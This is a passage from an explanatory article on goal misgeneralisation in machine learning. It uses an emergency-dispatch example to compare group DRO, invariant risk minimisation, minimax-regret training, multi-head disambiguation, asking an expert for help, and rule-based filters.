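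The most consistent method was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. It changes a training case just enough to flip the model's decision, and an expert then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered case goes into the training data with its original label. For example, a city could take the record of a psychiatric call where the crisis team was closest and edit it to move an ordinary ambulance nearer until the program chose the ambulance. An expert would say that the crisis team was still the right choice, and the city would have a new distinguishing call. This method can work even if the original record contains no distinguishing cases, whereas group DRO needs some from every group. However, the method requires a way to produce realistic altered cases and an expert to judge them.

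Group DRO protects against any change in how common the groups are, but not against a change within a group. If the 50 old calls were mostly burns and the new ones are mostly psychiatric, good results on the old calls are little evidence that the model will handle the new ones well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) addresses this weakness and introduces tests in which the makeup of the rare group changes between training and deployment.

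### Features that work in every setting

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several settings, such as districts, hospitals or years. It looks for features that have the same relationship with the right answer in every setting, meaning that cases with the same features have the same expected answer wherever they come from. A single decision rule based on those features can then be the best one in all the settings.

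*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) explains that IRM assumes misleading links vary between settings. Suppose each half of the city supplies 5,000 calls, and the distinguishing calls, where the closest unit cannot help, number 45 in the east and 5 in the west. Sending the closest unit is then right in 99.1% of eastern calls and 99.9% of western ones, while sending the closest unit able to help is right in all of them. IRM would favor the better rule, but only weakly, because the gap between the two halves is just 0.8 percentage points. If each half had 25 distinguishing calls, closeness would be equally reliable in both, and IRM would not reject it.

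Meeting the condition exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so most researchers use a simpler version, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is large if rescaling the program's scores would improve its predictions in one of the settings.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, from seven collections of images, each with several settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, hiding one setting at a time for testing. Average accuracy on the hidden settings was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, and 65.5% for a version of group DRO that treated each setting as a group. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers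 had reported larger gains, but often against weaker networks and with less careful tuning.

In one dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changed from setting to setting, which is the problem IRM was designed for. The result depended on which data the researchers used to tune each method. With data from the training settings, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With data from the hidden setting, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A city could not tune a method the second way because it would not have data from the changed city in advance.

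DomainBed is weaker evidence about proxies than its size suggests, because most of its datasets vary the look of the images without changing the link between image and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons. They also stress that every method assumes some kind of stability between settings, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

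Later papers also report problems with IRMv1. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), it does not reliably find stable features and can overfit to misleading ones. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of language tasks in which IRM added little to ordinary training, and notes that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the misleading link is.

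Other methods have done slightly better. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% over ordinary training on five benchmarks, although adding its technique to IRM made IRM worse. Ordinary training remains the standard baseline. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares against DomainBed's version of it and keeps data from the hidden setting out of model selection, because many claimed gains can disappear when methods are tested under the same conditions.

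### Searching for high regret

Group DRO and IRM both work with a fixed set of cases that people have divided up. *Minimax expected regret* lets a second program, called the *adversary*, choose the cases. The adversary looks for levels on which the learner falls far short of the best possible result, and the learner trains on them. The objective is

minimise over π: the largest G(π; Λ) among all distributions Λ

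where π is the learner's policy, Λ is a distribution over levels, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on that distribution. Against the closest-idle rule, the adversary can choose only distinguishing calls, which gives an average regret of 1. Against "send the closest unit able to help", no choice of calls gives a regret above 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a policy within ε of the best for this objective is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment. A policy that acts perfectly in every level has no regret under any distribution, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one in deployment. With ε at 0.005, the dispatcher could send at most 50 wrong units in 10,000 calls after the new vehicles arrived. Under Theorem 1, the same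 tolerance allowed a rule that sends 3,000 wrong units.

The simple form of the theorem assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level and that the adversary always finds the worst distribution. If the records omit something relevant, some regret is unavoidable and the bound has to allow for it. If the adversary falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

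An adversary that searches for low reward could get stuck on calls that no available unit can help with. Every policy earns 0 on such a call, so the learner gains nothing by training on it. Regret on the call is also 0, so an adversary that searches for high regret chooses other calls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case *reward* can still produce goal misgeneralisation if there are levels where every policy earns little reward.

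They tested two existing methods of this kind in small mazes. *Prioritised level replay* repeatedly draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. A draw of 1,000 of the city's old calls would contain about five distinguishing ones. If the program had not yet changed, 20 draws of that size would fill a store of 100 calls almost entirely with distinguishing ones. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

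The baseline was *domain randomisation*, which trains agents on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

| Maze task | Proxy | Share at which domain randomisation worked | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
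| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% | Depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret |

ACCEL with exact regret figures was the most reliable version and stayed robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. The researchers obtained those figures by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible outside a simple simulation. The practical alternative estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent average in a level from its best result there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the keys task. High scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret in those levels.

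A dispatcher could fail in the same way. If it had never sent a crisis team to a certain kind of call, the best recorded result and the recent average might both be 0, making the estimated regret 0. Having reviewers mark the right unit for each simulated call would solve this, because the best possible result would then always be known.

The adversary also has to be able to reach distinguishing levels. Prioritised level replay can't reach them if the original distribution contains none, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test where edits could make that change, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

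The method has a large advantage over group DRO because nobody has to name the proxy in advance. It does need a simulator that can produce cases where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and a reward that is correct in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. For example, if a city simulated psychiatric calls but still rewarded short drives, the measured regret of the closest-idle rule would be zero.

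### Keeping several rules until new labels arrive

A city could train several rules that fit the training data and then choose between them. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs, or *heads*, each of which learns to answer the labelled training cases correctly. The network also receives unlabelled cases from the new setting, and training pushes the heads to answer these differently. Someone then labels a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the head that answers the most of them correctly is selected.

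The method makes the heads' answers on the new cases close to statistically independent, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting the other's. Making the heads disagree as often as possible would not be enough, because two heads that always gave opposite answers could still be using the same feature.

One test used a version of the bird task in which every waterbird in the training images appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so a network could classify all of them correctly from the background alone. The selected head classified 82.4% of the worst group correctly, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks. With 4 labels from the new setting, the method did better than two others that used 128. On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles described earlier, it scored over 75% when the digit perfectly predicted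 the label in training, while ordinary training and group DRO did no better than guessing.

The results on hair colour were weaker. With the standard training data, the two-headed method scored 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. But Just Train Twice's score depended on tuning with group labels. Without them, it fell to 40.6%, while the two-headed method stayed at 55.0%.

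One head of the dispatcher might learn to send the closest idle unit, and another to send the closest unit able to help. The two heads disagree on 30% of new calls, so reviewing one of those calls would be enough to choose between them. If the city instead reviewed four random calls, there would be a 24% chance that the heads agreed on all four.

But too strong a preference for independence could push a head away from the better rule. On calls with two available units, the two rules agree 70% of the time, whereas independent heads that chose each unit half the time would agree only 50% of the time. The city could reduce this risk by using only new calls in which the available units have different crews. It would also have to wait until the new vehicles were in service, or at least simulate their calls, because the two rules make nearly the same choices on the old calls.

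### Asking an expert

A program could also leave difficult cases to someone else. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this with the CoinRun agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the expert. Whenever the original agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. They measured the cost of help as the percentage of time steps on which the agent asked, because the price of an expert's time varies too much between uses to build into the reward.

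They first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. Each of the five measures of uncertainty improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, when help would have been most useful.

Next, Trinh and colleagues used a detector of unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the screen itself. Yet neither version clearly beat asking for help at random moments, which did significantly better than all five measures of uncertainty. They suspect that random requests helped because these often came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

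To see how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random asking. The program that received the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible, on 6.1% of steps compared with 13.4% when it was not. This program had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, so no method that relied on it could detect that the coin had moved.

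The closest-idle dispatcher has a similar problem because its confidence is almost as high for wrong choices as for right ones. If it asked only when its confidence was low, it would probably miss its errors, as the confidence alarms described earlier would.

Asking the expert about random calls would help the city less than random questions helped the CoinRun agent, because advice on one call does not improve the decision on the next. If the expert was always right, asking about a random 10% of 10,000 calls would take 1,000 questions and prevent 300 of the 3,000 errors. Asking whenever the available units had different crews would prevent all 3,000, but somebody would first have to realise that crews mattered.

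Later work has not found a method that reliably asks for help at the right time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. The agent trained alone, then had to decide in unfamiliar tasks when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for using the expert's time. At the highest penalty, an agent that always gave the expert control would score about zero on average. No method was consistently best, and all scored well below the best possible policy.

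To choose between methods without access to the new tasks, Danesh and colleagues tested them with a deliberately undertrained agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the expert. This test predicted the results well enough that a better way of choosing between methods would not have closed the gap. They attribute the gap to the simple kinds of policy that the methods could choose from.

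Experts make mistakes too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) examined control programs that learn with help from an existing controller, such as a hand-designed walking controller. When the expert was nearly as good as the learner could become alone, one method did worse than learning without an expert. If the city's human dispatchers still sent the closest unit out of habit, the dispatch program would get the wrong answer from them no matter how well it timed its questions.

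### Requirements outside the learner

A city already knows some of what the dispatch program has to learn. It can write down which crews and equipment each kind of call needs, remove every free unit that doesn't qualify, and let the program choose among the rest. The program may still have learned only to pick the closest unit, but its choices now match the better rule exactly, because every unit it can choose is able to help.

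The filter requires a correct table of requirements, an accurate record of each crew's skills and a correct description of the call, but no distinguishing cases, simulator or reward. If call-takers recorded 10% of the 3,000 distinguishing calls as ones that any crew could handle, the filter would let the program make 300 errors. The city also needs a fallback for when no qualifying unit is free, such as sending the closest ambulance until a qualifying unit becomes available.

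A fixed filter handles gradual trade-offs badly. An ordinary crew 4 minutes away may do more good than a specialised one 40 minutes away, even if the table lists only the specialised crew. The city could keep the filter for requirements that have no exceptions and let the program weigh the others, but it would then have to check whether the program was using proxies for those.

Another limit is that a filter that only removes options can't correct a wrong refusal, such as the ward program's refusal of the remote stroke specialist. Removing the wrong units works for a dispatcher, who has to send one of the suitable units that remain, but an access program can always refuse.

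### A responder nobody imagined

Suppose the city starts sending drones that carry defibrillators. A drone may reach a patient in cardiac arrest long before an ambulance, but it helps only if somebody beside the patient can use the defibrillator. When the city trained its dispatcher, nobody had thought of a responder that depends on a bystander.

Group DRO has no group for such calls. None of the old districts had a drone, so IRM can't learn from them whether the drone's features are reliable. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes this need for overlap between settings as a fundamental limit of learning stable features. Minimax regret's guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce, and a simulator built around ambulances can't produce a drone.

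A broader simulator would help the dispatcher handle some unfamiliar situations. Engineers could describe each unit by the treatments it offers instead of by its name, then train the dispatcher on invented units with random combinations of treatments. The dispatcher would have to match treatments to the patient's needs, so it might use a crisis team correctly on the first day. But if the records have no field for "someone is with the patient", training on them would not teach the dispatcher when to send a drone. Reviewers would also need to decide what counts as a good result when the drone arrives and nobody can use it.

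The methods that use information from after the change are more useful. Diversify and Disambiguate can work with unlabelled calls from the new service, as long as one of its heads can learn a suitable rule from the available features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest asking for help as an option when no distinguishing level is available before deployment. The request should not depend on the program's confidence, because the program may not detect what is new about the drone.

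A written filter can treat any unit type missing from its table as unable to help. A drone would then stay on the ground until someone added it to the table, and people could die if the update was slow. The software could instead pass a call to a human dispatcher whenever an unlisted type is among the three nearest units. If this happened in 8% of calls, dispatchers would have to decide 800 of every 10,000. When they rejected a closer drone because the caller was alone, and recorded that reason, they would create cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, which the old record could not have contained.
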